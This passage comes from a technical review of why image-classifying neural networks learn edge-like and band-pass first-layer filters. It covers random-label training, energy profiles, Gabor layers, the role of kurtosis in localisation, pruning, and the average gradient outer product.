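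The result shows that training a convolutional network on photographs doesn't guarantee Gabor filters, but it doesn't identify the cause. Leutenegger attributes the colour patches to CIFAR-10, but his networks also differed from AlexNet in image resolution, depth and the amount of training data. Training the same small network on larger photographs, and a larger network on all of CIFAR-10, would separate these possibilities. He has since warned that the paper's main result, a comparison with human brain scans, depends on how one analyses the data. The filter measurements don't depend on that comparison, but he did not repeat them.

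The table sets out the cases by architecture, with the layer and the kind of comparison that each result concerns.

| Architecture and layer | Filter size (pixels) | Training data | What was compared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet without the processor split, first layer | 11 × 11 | ImageNet | Single units | Correlations from near 1 down to about 0.3 |
| InceptionV1, first layer | 7 × 7 | ImageNet | Kinds of filter, by eye | Mostly Gabor and colour-contrast filters, but messy |
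| VGG-11, first layer | 3 × 3, 5 × 5, 7 × 7 | ImageNet | Spatial statistics | Different from later layers |
| VGG-11, second layer onwards | 3 × 3, 5 × 5, 7 × 7 | ImageNet; also CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Spatial statistics | Nearly the same eigenvectors throughout |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, depthwise layers | 7 × 7 | ImageNet | Clusters of single filters | Eight shapes suffice, mostly blobs and first derivatives |
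| Vision transformers, patch embedding | 14 × 14 or 16 × 16 | ImageNet | Principal components of the filters, by eye | Different after DeiT III and DINOv2 |
| Small three-layer convolutional network, first layer | – | 8,000 CIFAR-10 images | Kinds of filter and peakedness | Colour patches, little change from untrained filters |

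## Whether the task requires these filters: random labels, frozen layers and whitening

The most natural explanation for the recurring filters is that recognition needs them. Edges outline objects, very fine detail is often noise, and very coarse variation often comes from the lighting. If this explanation is right, there is no reason to expect a network trained on random labels to learn the same kind of first layer, and a network whose first layer is left untrained should classify less accurately. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on small images.

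### Learning from random labels

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained a 16-layer VGG network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 photographs whose labels they had drawn by chance. The network could only memorise these labels. They then continued training on 25,000 other photographs. The network learned the new set faster than a fresh network did, whether the new labels were real or random. Larger weights can speed up later training by themselves, so the researchers first scaled the weights back to their original size, and the advantage remained. The network must therefore have learned something about photographs in general. (With other starting weights and a different number of random classes, the first phase slowed the second one down. Maennel and colleagues attribute this to units in the later layers that had become inactive.)

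Maennel and colleagues traced part of the benefit of training on random labels to the covariance of the first-layer weights. They proved that, on average over training runs, the trained weights have the same principal components as the inputs if the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, the starting weights have no preferred direction, and the labels are random. The result holds for any learning rate, number of classes or design of the later layers.

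The proof uses symmetry. Write a filter as a sum of the inputs' principal components, **w** = *a*₁**e**₁ + *a*₂**e**₂ + …, and assume that no two components have the same variance. Now reverse the sign of the first component in every input and in every starting filter. All the dot products stay the same, so training takes the same course and ends with the same filters, except that *a*₁ has the opposite sign. The reversed inputs and starting weights were just as likely as the original ones, and the labels have no connection to either. Both outcomes are therefore equally likely, which means that

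$$E[a_1a_2]=E[(-a_1)a_2]=-E[a_1a_2]=0$$

The same argument applies to every pair of components, so the weights are uncorrelated along the inputs' principal components. With real labels the argument can fail, because an input with one component reversed might belong to a different class. Maennel and colleagues suggest that it still holds approximately for a first layer, because a small patch, such as 3 by 3 pixels, contains almost no information about the class.

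The symmetry also shows why this result cannot explain edge filters. A Gabor filter is a sum of many components, and the sum forms an edge only with certain combinations of signs. Under the assumptions of the proof, reversing any of the signs gives an equally likely filter, and most combinations would give a filter that spreads over the patch without forming an edge.

The alignment also occurred with real photographs, which are not Gaussian. In a small network with 256 first-layer filters, the principal components of the weights stayed close to those of CIFAR-10 patches throughout training, with both real and random labels. Maennel and colleagues also pooled the 5 by 5 filters of 70 residual networks trained on random labels. The leading components of these weights visibly resembled components of the patches, although the resemblance was not evident from individual filters.

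The alignment determines the directions but not how strongly the filters respond along each one. In experiments by Maennel and colleagues, this strength usually rose with the standard deviation of the inputs along a component and then fell again for the largest values. Their informal explanation is that strong components produce larger gradients, so their weights grow faster, but the strongest would dominate the others if training did not limit them.

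They then replaced the trained filters of a small network with random ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the learned covariance. The new filters reproduced almost all of the faster training. The replacement would have removed any edge shapes in the original filters, so in this network the benefit came from the covariance rather than the shapes. In another experiment, they built all three convolutional layers of a network from the statistics of its inputs, without training on random labels. After 100 training steps its test accuracy was 40 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps the gap was smaller, at 56 per cent compared with 53 per cent.

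### Energy profiles

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, turned the strength along each component into a way of comparing networks. For *K* filters **w**ₖ and principal components **u**ᵢ of the patches, the energy profile is the list of values *e*ᵢ given by

$$e_i^2=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mathbf w_k\cdot\mathbf u_i)^2$$

This is the average squared response of the filters to component *i*. Maennel and colleagues plotted the same quantity, except that they subtracted the average filter. Two networks have similar first layers by this measure if their profiles are highly correlated across the components. The 3 by 3 colour filters of a VGG network have 27 components.

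Chowers and Weiss compared networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. The table gives the correlations between energy profiles. ResNet18 is a residual network with 18 layers.

| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 with different random starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG-11 with different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
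| VGG-11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| VGG-11 with true and with random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| VGG-11 after and before training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

The trained filters responded most to intermediate spatial frequencies and much less to very coarse or very fine patterns. Training on random labels produced nearly the same profile, so the network could acquire it without learning to recognise what the images showed.

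The last row is less informative than it looks, because untrained filters respond about equally to every component. A correlation only compares how two profiles vary around their averages, and the variation in a flat profile is mostly noise, which would have a correlation near zero with almost anything. The agreement among trained networks is more informative.

### Freezing a random first layer

Chowers and Weiss tested the second prediction by giving VGG networks of various depths random first-layer filters and training only the later layers. On CIFAR-10, the later layers of the deeper networks learned to work with the random filters, and these networks reached almost the same loss and accuracy as networks in which every layer was trained, on both training images and new ones.

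This seems to contradict Yosinski and colleagues, who found that accuracy on ImageNet dropped quickly when they froze one or two random layers. Filter size could explain much of the difference, because freezing a random layer does much less harm when the filters are small. A VGG first layer computes 64 responses from 27 pixel values. For a typical patch, about half of the responses remain above zero after rectification, and 32 random weighted sums are enough to recover the 27 values. AlexNet's first layer computes 96 responses from 363 values, so random filters can discard detail that later layers never recover.

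The experiment shows that a deep VGG network can classify CIFAR-10 without the usual energy profile, but the profile may still be useful during training. Gradient descent changes a weight because the change lowers the loss at that moment, even if later layers could have achieved the same improvement on their own. The two networks may also differ in accuracy on noisy images, although they are equally accurate on clean photographs.

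### A linear network that learns from accidental correlations

If the labels hardly matter, the profile must come from the images and the training procedure. Chowers and Weiss calculated how this could happen in a much simpler network, with one layer of filters and no nonlinearity. It averages each filter's response over the whole image and adds the averages together to give a single number *ŷ*. If **p̄** is the average patch of an image and **v** is the sum of the filters, the output is

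$$\hat y=\sum_k\mathbf w_k\cdot\bar{\mathbf p}=\mathbf v\cdot\bar{\mathbf p}$$

Training reduces the squared difference between *ŷ* and the label *y*. The gradient is the same for every filter, so each step adds the same vector to all of them. The sum of the filters changes by

$$\mathbf v\;\leftarrow\;\mathbf v-\eta\,(A\mathbf v-\mathbf b),\qquad A=E[\bar{\mathbf p}\,\bar{\mathbf p}^{\top}],\quad \mathbf b=E[y\,\bar{\mathbf p}]$$

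where η is the learning rate with some constant factors absorbed into it.

The calculation now needs an assumption about the images, that different patches of an image are uncorrelated with each other. The average patch then has the same principal components as single patches, with variances that are smaller by a constant factor, which η can also absorb. Let λᵢ² be the variance of the patches along component *i*. Each component of **v** changes independently of the others:

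$$v_i(t)=(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)\,v_i(t-1)+\eta\,b_i$$

Starting from very small weights, *t* steps add up to a geometric series:

$$v_i(t)=\eta\,b_i\sum_{n=0}^{t-1}(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^n=b_i\,\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i^2}$$

The labels enter only through *b*ᵢ, the average product of the label and component *i*. Chowers and Weiss assume that the labels are uncorrelated with each component. With unlimited data *b*ᵢ would then be zero and the network would learn nothing. In any finite set of images, however, a few coincidences remain, and their typical size is proportional to the standard deviation λᵢ of the component. Putting λᵢ in place of *b*ᵢ gives the energy profile:

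$$e_i\;\propto\;\frac{\big|1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t\big|}{\lambda_i}$$

The published formula also divides by η², which does not change the profile's shape. It does not depend on the labels, so it predicts the same profile whether they are true or random.

Three components with variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 are enough to show how the profile develops. They could stand for a coarse, a medium and a fine pattern. The table uses η = 0.5.

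| Training steps | λ² = 1 (coarse) | λ² = 0.1 (medium) | λ² = 0.01 (fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 3.14 | 3.94 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.16 | 9.93 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 3.16 | 10.00 |

After one step the filters respond most to the coarse pattern, because it has the largest gradient. After 10 steps the coarse weights have stopped growing and the fine ones have barely started, so the filters respond most to the medium pattern, which is the band-pass shape of the trained networks. After 1,000 steps the response is close to 1/λ everywhere, the gain that gives every component equal variance.

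For a small learning rate, the peak lies at a variance of about 1.26/(η*t*). If power falls as 1/*f*², the peak frequency grows with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps doubles it. Like the simplified retinal filter, the curve rises in proportion to *f* below the peak and falls as 1/*f* above it. Noise causes the fall in Atick and Redlich's theory, but in the linear network the fall occurs because training stops before it reaches the weak components.

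Chowers and Weiss describe the final state as whitening, but in a weaker sense than the one defined at the beginning. In the limit, responses at different positions in the image become uncorrelated. The outputs of different filters, however, end up almost perfectly correlated, because every filter in this network receives the same changes and they become near-copies of one another.

### Whether the formula applies to trained classifiers

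The assumption about labels looks reasonable, since Chowers and Weiss measured correlations near zero between labels and components for both CIFAR-10 and ten classes of ImageNet. But the assumption about patches is false for photographs, where they found that the colours of two pixels 10 pixels apart still have a correlation above 0.5.

This is a serious problem for the derivation, because the linear network averages its responses over the whole image. Take a filter with weights −1 and 1, and apply it at every position along a row of 32 pixels. The average response is

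$$\frac{(p_2-p_1)+(p_3-p_2)+\dots+(p_{32}-p_{31})}{31}=\frac{p_{32}-p_1}{31}$$

All the pixels in between cancel. The same happens with any filter whose weights sum to zero in each colour, so this network could detect little besides the average colour in real photographs with overlapping patches. The theorem's uncorrelated patches don't overlap in this way.

A second weakness is Chowers and Weiss's claim that the size of the accidental correlations *b*ᵢ settles close to its expected value as the dataset grows. The fluctuations shrink at the same rate as the expected value, so for the Gaussian variable in their proof, the standard deviation of |*b*ᵢ| stays at about three quarters of its mean, however many images there are. The formula therefore describes an average over many label sets or outputs better than it describes a single run with one output.

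Given these gaps, the evidence for the formula is its fit to real networks, which is better than its derivation would suggest. Chowers and Weiss kept the learning rate constant and chose the number of steps *t* that gave the best fit. The correlation between the formula and the measured profile was 0.94 for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on CelebA, and between 0.91 and 0.96 for networks that had to separate only two classes, such as dogs and frogs. It averaged 0.90 for five publicly available ImageNet models and was about 0.1 for untrained filters. Because *t* was fitted rather than set to the actual length of training, the comparison tests the predicted family of shapes but not the predicted timing.

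Trained first-layer filters also removed some of the correlation between positions, reducing it to about 0.2 at a distance of 10 pixels. Perfect whitening would have reduced it to zero. A hundred sets of random filters left it almost as high as in the original pixels.

### Changing the labels and the images

Chowers and Weiss also intervened on the two supposed causes separately, which is better evidence than a fit. In one experiment, they changed the labels by measuring each CIFAR-10 image's total energy along one principal component and dividing the images into ten equal classes from lowest to highest energy. They did this for all 27 components. With labels based on the 15th component, for example, the correlation between the profile learned with these labels and the one learned with random labels dropped to about zero. The drop was larger for components that a network with random labels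 hardly learned.

The task can therefore shape the first layer if the classes depend on a particular pattern. True and random labels produce similar filters for ordinary object classes, which are hard to tell apart from small patches, but the filters might differ for a task such as sorting textures.

The same experiment shows a limit of the linear theory. Suppose the chosen component is a contrast between left and right. Mirroring an image reverses the component's sign but leaves its energy unchanged, so if mirrored images are equally common, the component is uncorrelated with the energy-based label. The theorem's assumption would still hold for that component, but a real network can learn a different profile because its nonlinearity lets it measure energy.

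In the other experiment, they left the labels unchanged, multiplied one component of every patch by a constant, and changed the filter spacing so that the altered patches did not overlap. Changing the image statistics was enough to change the first layer. Networks with true and random labels again had similar profiles, and the formula matched both once it used the new variance.

### What an energy profile leaves out

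Rotating a set of filters does not change its energy profile, so the profile cannot distinguish edge-like filters from other rotations of the same set. In the two-pixel whitening example, the brightness–contrast pair and the centre-surround pair have identical profiles. Likewise, the principal components of 11 by 11 patches could be scaled to match AlexNet's profile exactly without producing any localised edges.

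Energy profiles help explain why trained first layers favour intermediate frequencies, and why this preference recurs across random initialisations, network designs and labels. They don't explain localisation or orientation. Most of the networks in these experiments also had 3 by 3 filters, which are small enough to be localised whatever their weights.

### Fixing the first layer to Gabor functions

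Freezing random filters tests whether Gabor filters are necessary. Researchers have also built Gabor filters into the first layer to test whether they are sufficient and whether they bring advantages that ordinary accuracy doesn't measure.

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019), in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, replaced up to three early layers of several networks with Gabor filters that had trainable parameters. Accuracy changed little in most cases. It fell from 92.0 to 91.4 per cent for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, rose slightly for one network on photographs of house numbers, and fell most, from 67.5 to 64.5 per cent, for VGG16 on CIFAR-100. This agrees with the ImageNet result of Alekseev and Bobe. Gabor filters are close to sufficient as a first layer, but random filters were also close to sufficient in the deep networks of Chowers and Weiss.

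The Gabor networks did better against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image chosen to make the network misclassify it. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 30.1 per cent with Gabor layers and 23.6 per cent without. The Gabor networks also did better in most of the other comparisons.

It is doubtful that the Gabor shape itself produced this advantage. Unlike an ordinary first layer, the new layers filter each colour channel separately and rectify the results before mixing them. The Gabor filters also usually had a lower maximum gain, so they amplified small disturbances less. Pérez and colleagues added a training penalty that lowered the gain further by shrinking the Gaussian envelope, which pushes a filter towards a single bright pixel. Robustness improved again in most cases. The accuracy of a small network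 on handwritten digits, for example, rose from 7.9 to 22.7 per cent under a medium-strength attack. Because the penalty usually improved robustness while making the filters less like edge detectors, low gain is at least as plausible a cause as orientation.

Other researchers fixed the filters completely. Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021) report in *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation* that fixed banks of Gabor filters made networks more tolerant of noise. Accuracy on kinds of image not used in training was around 20 to 35 per cent better than with ordinary training. Freeman (2026) describes in *Making neural networks more neural* a network by Kang and colleagues with hard-wired receptive fields in its first layer. After training on photographs, it also performed well on sketches, and better than conventional networks did.

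Morita and Okuno (2026), in *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs*, tested a smaller change of conditions. They took 8,400 greyscale pictures of ten objects, trained networks on those from one camera distance, and tested the networks on those from the other three. Some networks received the pictures directly, and others received the output of fixed Gabor filters at four orientations. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four training distances. MobileNetV2 is a compact network designed for small devices.

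| Input to the network | ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 92.1% | 87.4% | 61.9% |
| Gabor filters, one phase | 88.2% | 86.4% | 66.0% |
| Gabor filters, two phases | 91.1% | 87.6% | 66.3% |
| Gabor filters, two phases at different scales | 94.4% | 88.9% | 68.6% |

Morita and Okuno found that only AlexNet, which has the fewest layers, improved with every set of filters. They found no significant difference for the other two networks. They also trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each stage of ResNet18, and accuracy peaked at an earlier stage when the network had received Gabor-filtered pictures. The fixed filters seem to do some of the processing that a deep network's later layers could do anyway, much as later layers compensated for random filters in the VGG networks. Separating the effect of Gabor filters from that of any fixed first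 layer would require the same tests with a random filter bank of equal gain.

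## How supervised training produces localised and oriented filters

The energy-profile formula doesn't explain why training produces edge filters instead of another set with the same profile. The objectives of sparse coding and ICA favour edge filters, but a classifier's objective does not, so the preference must come from how gradient descent trains nonlinear units on images.

### Telling two correlation lengths apart

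In a convolutional network, the small window already limits where a filter's weights can lie. A fully connected network is a better test of localisation because every first-layer unit receives the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained such a network on artificial images of 28 by 28 pixels. They drew a smooth Gaussian random image *z*, in which the correlation between two pixels depends only on their separation, and passed each pixel through an S-shaped function ψ:

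$$x_i=\frac{\psi(g\,z_i)}{Z(g)}$$

The constant *Z*(*g*) keeps the variance at 1. With a small gain *g*, the function is nearly linear and the images stay close to Gaussian. With a large gain, almost every pixel becomes black or white, with sharp boundaries between the regions. The excess kurtosis of a single pixel falls from 0 towards −2 as the gain rises. It is −1.2 at *g* = 1, where the pixel values are uniformly distributed.

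The network had to distinguish images with a correlation length of a tenth of the image width from images with a correlation length of a fifth. With 100 hidden units, it was right more than 98 per cent of the time. About half of the units, those that detected the longer correlations, developed localised weights. The others developed oscillating patterns that covered the whole image. The localised receptive fields were spread across the image. In a one-dimensional version of the task, they closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network.

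Ingrosso and Goldt measured localisation with the inverse participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{IPR}(\mathbf w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\big(\sum_i w_i^2\big)^2}$$

which is 1 for a single nonzero weight and 1/*n* for *n* equal weights. Twenty equal weights score 0.05, and 784 equal weights score 0.0013. Twenty scattered weights would score the same as twenty adjacent ones, so the measure has to accompany pictures of the filters.

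When trained on Gaussian images with the same covariances as the original ones, the network still solved the task, with slightly lower accuracy, but none of its units became localised. Their weights became sums of a few gratings instead. The two datasets differ only in statistics beyond covariance, so those statistics must cause the localisation.

They also take effect later in training. In a network with eight hidden units, the test errors on the two datasets were the same until the weights began to localise. As the errors diverged, the excess kurtosis of the units' responses fell from about zero to negative values.

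To find the cause, Ingrosso and Goldt simplified the network to one unit with a cubic nonlinearity. Leaving out the average over the two classes, its weights change according to

$$\frac{d\mathbf w}{dt}=c_2\,C\,\mathbf w+c_4\,\Delta T(\mathbf w,\mathbf w,\mathbf w)$$

The fourth-order cumulant array Δ*T* measures how groups of four pixels vary together beyond what their covariances imply, and is zero for Gaussian images. The last term is proportional to the gradient of *E*[*s*⁴] − 3(*E*[*s*²])², the additive quantity used in the kurtosis example with two sparse sources. The weights did not localise at any gain without this term. When it was included, they became more localised as the gain increased, and their width followed that of the strongest component of Δ*T*.

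### The learning equation for one neuron

Images can depart from Gaussian statistics in many ways, and not all of them produce localised filters. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, studied a single rectified unit, *ŷ* = max(0, **w** · **x**), which learns to output 1 for images with long-range correlations and 0 for images with short-range ones. They assumed that shifting an image or reversing its sign leaves it equally probable, and that distant pixels are nearly independent. With many pixels, the weights early in training follow

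$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{d\mathbf w}{dt}=\varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1\mathbf w}{\sqrt{\mathbf w^{\top}\Sigma_1\mathbf w}}\right)-(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,\mathbf w$$

Here τ is the learning rate, Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the short-range and long-range images, and the function φ acts on each entry separately.

The second term depends only on covariances and grows with the weights, so it limits their size. The first term determines their shape. If pixels have a variance of 1, the quantity inside φ is the correlation *a* between a pixel and the neuron's response to long-range images. Doubling all the weights doesn't change *a*. Nearby pixels are correlated, so multiplying by Σ₁ averages each weight with its neighbours, and *a* is large wherever a group of neighbouring weights is large.

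For small *a*,

$$\varphi(a)\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\left(a-\frac{\kappa\,a^3}{6}\right)$$

where κ is the excess kurtosis of a single pixel. The following values come from the full formula for φ, for three kinds of pixel with a variance of 1.

| Pixel values | Excess kurtosis | φ(0.2) | φ(0.8) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | −2 | 0.162 | 0.818 | 5.1-fold |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.160 | 0.638 | 4-fold |
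| 0 nine times out of ten, otherwise ±3.16 | 7 | 0.152 | 0.316 | 2.1-fold |

With black and white pixels, a correlation four times as large makes the growth term about five times as large. Weights that are already large therefore grow more than proportionally, and the filter concentrates where they are. With heavy-tailed pixels, large weights grow less than proportionally, and the filter stays spread out.

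With Gaussian pixels, φ is a straight line. Gratings are eigenvectors of both covariance matrices, so training cannot turn one grating into another, and they affect one another only through the overall strength of the response. Training selects the frequency at which long-range images contribute the largest share of the total variance, and the neuron's weights become a sinusoid at that frequency.

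Lufkin and colleagues therefore conclude that the neuron learns a localised field if single pixels have sufficiently negative excess kurtosis, but not if it is sufficiently positive. The rule is less reliable when excess kurtosis is near zero, because φ can lie below the straight line for small *a* and above it for large *a*.

### Why the neuron prefers negative kurtosis

Sparse coding rewards responses with *positive* excess kurtosis, so it is surprising that this neuron needs the opposite sign in its pixels. The difference is visible in the loss. If images and their negatives are equally common, and half of the images belong to each class, the average squared error is exactly

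$$L=\frac12-\frac12E_1|s|+\frac14\big(E_0[s^2]+E_1[s^2]\big)$$

where *s* = **w** · **x**, and *E*₀ and *E*₁ are averages over the short-range and long-range images. Training increases the average absolute response to long-range images while keeping the variances small. Olshausen and Field's |*x*| penalty does the reverse. For a given variance, the average absolute response is largest when the response always has the same magnitude, which means an excess kurtosis of −2.

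Suppose that pixels are independent with variance 1, and that the filter's weight vector has length 1. If every pixel is −1 or 1, a filter on one pixel has an average absolute response of 1. A filter spread evenly over many pixels has a nearly Gaussian response, with an average absolute value of 0.80, so the localised filter is better. With the heavy-tailed pixels in the table, the spread-out filter is better because it still averages about 0.80, while the single-pixel filter averages only 0.32.

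The same loss explains why elliptical data should not produce localised filters. In an *elliptical* distribution, the contours of equal probability are ellipses. Gaussian distributions are elliptical, and so are some distributions with much heavier tails. When the pixels follow such a distribution, every weighted sum of them has the same distribution apart from its scale, so *E*₁|*s*| is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. The loss therefore depends on the filter only through covariances, however large the kurtosis is. Lufkin and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the two covariance matrices, the neuron's filter becomes a sinusoid. They confirmed this with three elliptical distributions, one of which gives the response infinite kurtosis. The learned filters differed from fitted sinusoids by 4 to 10 per cent of the filters' length.

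Eichhorn and colleagues' two-parameter model, which described photographs better than ICA did, is also elliptical. If photographs followed this model exactly, this neuron would learn gratings from them.

Simulations supported the kurtosis rule for two families of artificial images. Across 30 random starting points, the inverse participation ratio was close to 1 when the excess kurtosis was clearly negative and close to 0 when it was positive. In another test with black and white pixels, the learning equation predicted the exact position of the filter's peak in 26 of 28 runs.

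The rule also held in networks with ten hidden units and fixed output weights. Filters were localised at an excess kurtosis of −0.93 and oscillated across the whole input at 3.28. When the output weights were also trained, some filters failed to localise even at −1.17. ICA produced localised filters at an excess kurtosis of 7.66. It optimises for departures from a Gaussian in any direction, whereas the neuron's loss favours departures in one direction.

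Localisation in a supervised network therefore doesn't show that the network has learned a sparse code. The theory also depends on this particular loss and nonlinearity. A unit in a deep classifier has no target of its own, and the layers above it could push it towards a different kind of response.

### Pruned networks and photographs

The artificial tasks are very different from object recognition. Ingrosso and Goldt acknowledge that fully connected networks do not develop localised receptive fields through ordinary training to classify photographs. Pellegrini and Biroli found that also removing weak connections can produce such fields.

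Iterative magnitude pruning trains a network, deletes the weights closest to zero, resets the others to their values from early in training, and trains again. Deleting 30 per cent of the remaining weights in each of ten rounds leaves 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 per cent, of the original weights. The surviving connections of many first-layer units cluster in a small part of the image.

Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, repeated this comparison with the 32 by 32 pixel version of ImageNet and Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance. Pruning produced localised receptive fields for the photographs but only diffuse ones for the Gaussian images. This extends the comparison from artificial textures to photographs, though only for pruned networks.

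Redman and colleagues also found that the kurtosis of the units' responses rose as pruning continued. It rose less when they pruned in a single step, and random deletion did not raise it significantly. They then calculated how the kurtosis would change if they removed one weight at a time. On average, removing the weights due for deletion in the next round would make the responses less Gaussian, while removing weights that survived longer would make them more Gaussian. They suggest a feedback loop in which localised fields and non-Gaussian responses reinforce each other. The evidence fits this idea but does not establish it, because they did not change the kurtosis independently of the pruning.

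The excess kurtosis of these responses was positive, which Redman and colleagues contrast with the negative value that Lufkin and colleagues require. But the two values describe different things. Lufkin and colleagues' condition applies to single pixels, whereas Redman and colleagues measured weighted sums of pixels. A bounded pixel value can have negative excess kurtosis while a filter that detects rare edges has heavy-tailed responses. (Redman and colleagues also cite Ingrosso and Goldt for an increase in kurtosis during localisation, but the earlier paper reports a decrease.)

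Lufkin and colleagues did not test their neuron on natural images, so their results do not show whether the one-neuron theory applies to photographs. Photographs violate one of the theory's assumptions because contrast varies from one photograph to another, which makes distant pixels depend on each other.

### Filter covariance and the average gradient outer product

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, start from the trained network instead. The gradient of its output *f* with respect to a patch **p** shows which small change to the patch would alter the output most. Multiplying this gradient by its own transpose and averaging over images and positions gives the average gradient outer product (AGOP). Their ansatz, a proposed relationship without a general proof, is that

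$$W^{\top}W\;\propto\;E\big[\nabla_{\mathbf p}f\,(\nabla_{\mathbf p}f)^{\top}\big]$$

where the rows of *W* are the filters. The left side is the average product of each filter with itself, multiplied by the number of filters.

Beaglehole and colleagues tested this in AlexNet and in all the VGG and ResNet models for ImageNet in the PyTorch software library. The correlation between the entries of the two matrices was usually above 0.9, including in every layer of AlexNet and of the 13-layer VGG network. The correlations were lower before training. In smaller networks, larger patches reduced the correlation slightly.

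High correlations are less surprising once one applies the chain rule. Let **s** = *W***p** be the filters' responses. Then ∇ₚ*f* = *W*ᵀ∇ₛ*f*, and

$$E\big[\nabla_{\mathbf p}f\,(\nabla_{\mathbf p}f)^{\top}\big]=W^{\top}K\,W,\qquad K=E\big[\nabla_{\mathbf s}f\,(\nabla_{\mathbf s}f)^{\top}\big]$$

Both sides of the ansatz therefore contain the same filters. If *K* is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that the output is equally sensitive to every filter and the sensitivities are uncorrelated, the two sides are exactly proportional whatever the filters look like, so forty patches of noise would satisfy the ansatz just as forty Gabor filters would.

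The ansatz is therefore essentially a claim about how the later layers use the filters. In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) show that the correlation is equivalent to an alignment between the weight matrix and the gradients at the units' inputs, and they trace this alignment to gradient descent. Their result explains why the two matrices become correlated, but it doesn't explain why either contains edges.

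The theorem in the 2023 paper has a similar limit. It covers one step of gradient descent from weights that are all zero. Under its assumptions, the output depends equally on every position at the start, so the first step gives

$$W=\eta\,\mathbf u\,\mathbf b^{\top},\qquad \mathbf b=\sum_{\text{images}}y\sum_{\text{patches}}\mathbf p$$

where **u** contains one number for each filter and η absorbs constant factors. Every filter is a multiple of the same pattern **b**, the sum of patches weighted by their labels. Both sides of the ansatz are then proportional to **bb**ᵀ. The proof is exact, but a layer with only one pattern can't contain filters at many orientations.

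Later work shows that the ansatz does not hold in every trained network. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, studied a version for gradients with respect to the whole input. For linear networks with *L* layers, they proved that the weight matrix product is proportional to the AGOP raised to the power 1/*L*. They also constructed nonlinear networks that fit their training data arbitrarily closely but violate the relationship.

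*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) offers an alternative for networks trained with weight decay. Once training has converged, the gradient of the loss ℓ exactly balances the decay μ*W*. For a layer with inputs **h**ᵢ from *n* examples, multiplying this balance by *W*ᵀ gives

$$W^{\top}W=-\frac{1}{n\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\nabla_{\mathbf h_i}\ell)\,\mathbf h_i^{\top}$$

This equation follows from the training objective without assuming a form for the solution. But the gradients on its right-hand side depend on the trained network, so it gives a condition that the final weights satisfy and does not predict their shape.

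### Edge detectors without a neural network

Beaglehole and colleagues have better evidence from a method with no trained filters. A kernel machine predicts an image's label by comparing the image with every training example, using a fixed measure of similarity. Their algorithm fits such a machine, computes the AGOP of its predictions over patches, uses the resulting matrix *M* to change how the similarity measure weights each patch, and repeats these steps. *M* starts as the identity matrix, so it does not initially favour edges.

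After training on photographs of house numbers, the leading eigenvectors of *M* looked like edge detectors, and the same matrix also highlighted edges in ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on the house numbers rose from 81.4 to 85.0 per cent, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed at 37.6 per cent. The AGOP comes from a predictor without first-layer weights, so the chain-rule objection doesn't apply. Fitting labels to images can therefore produce edge-like structure without backpropagation through a layer of filters.

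The highlighted edges are weaker evidence about the shape of the filters. A patch appears bright in these pictures if **p**ᵀ*M***p** is large. Consider a matrix that only subtracts the average brightness of a grey patch with *n* pixels:

$$M=I-\frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top},\qquad \mathbf p^{\top}M\,\mathbf p=\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

This matrix gives 0 on a uniform grey 3 by 3 patch. It gives 2 on a patch with a black column beside two white ones, and also on a patch with a black row above two white ones. It would also trace the outlines of objects, but it has no preference for any orientation or position.

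The eigenvectors of *M* are ambiguous in the same way as principal components. The patches measured 3 by 3 or 7 by 7 pixels, and a coarse grating looks like an edge at that size. *M*, like an energy profile, also does not determine the individual filters. In a deeper version of the method, Beaglehole and colleagues drew random filters from a Gaussian distribution with covariance *M*. This version reached 87.3 per cent on the house numbers, compared with 84.5 per cent for a convolutional network with three convolutional layers, so the covariance was useful without a particular set of edge filters.

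They call the AGOP the mathematical origin of edge detectors and conclude that edges emerge from the nature of the task. The first claim is too strong for Gabor-like filters, because the AGOP does not determine localisation. The second is hard to reconcile with the random-label experiments.

### Symmetry and Fourier features

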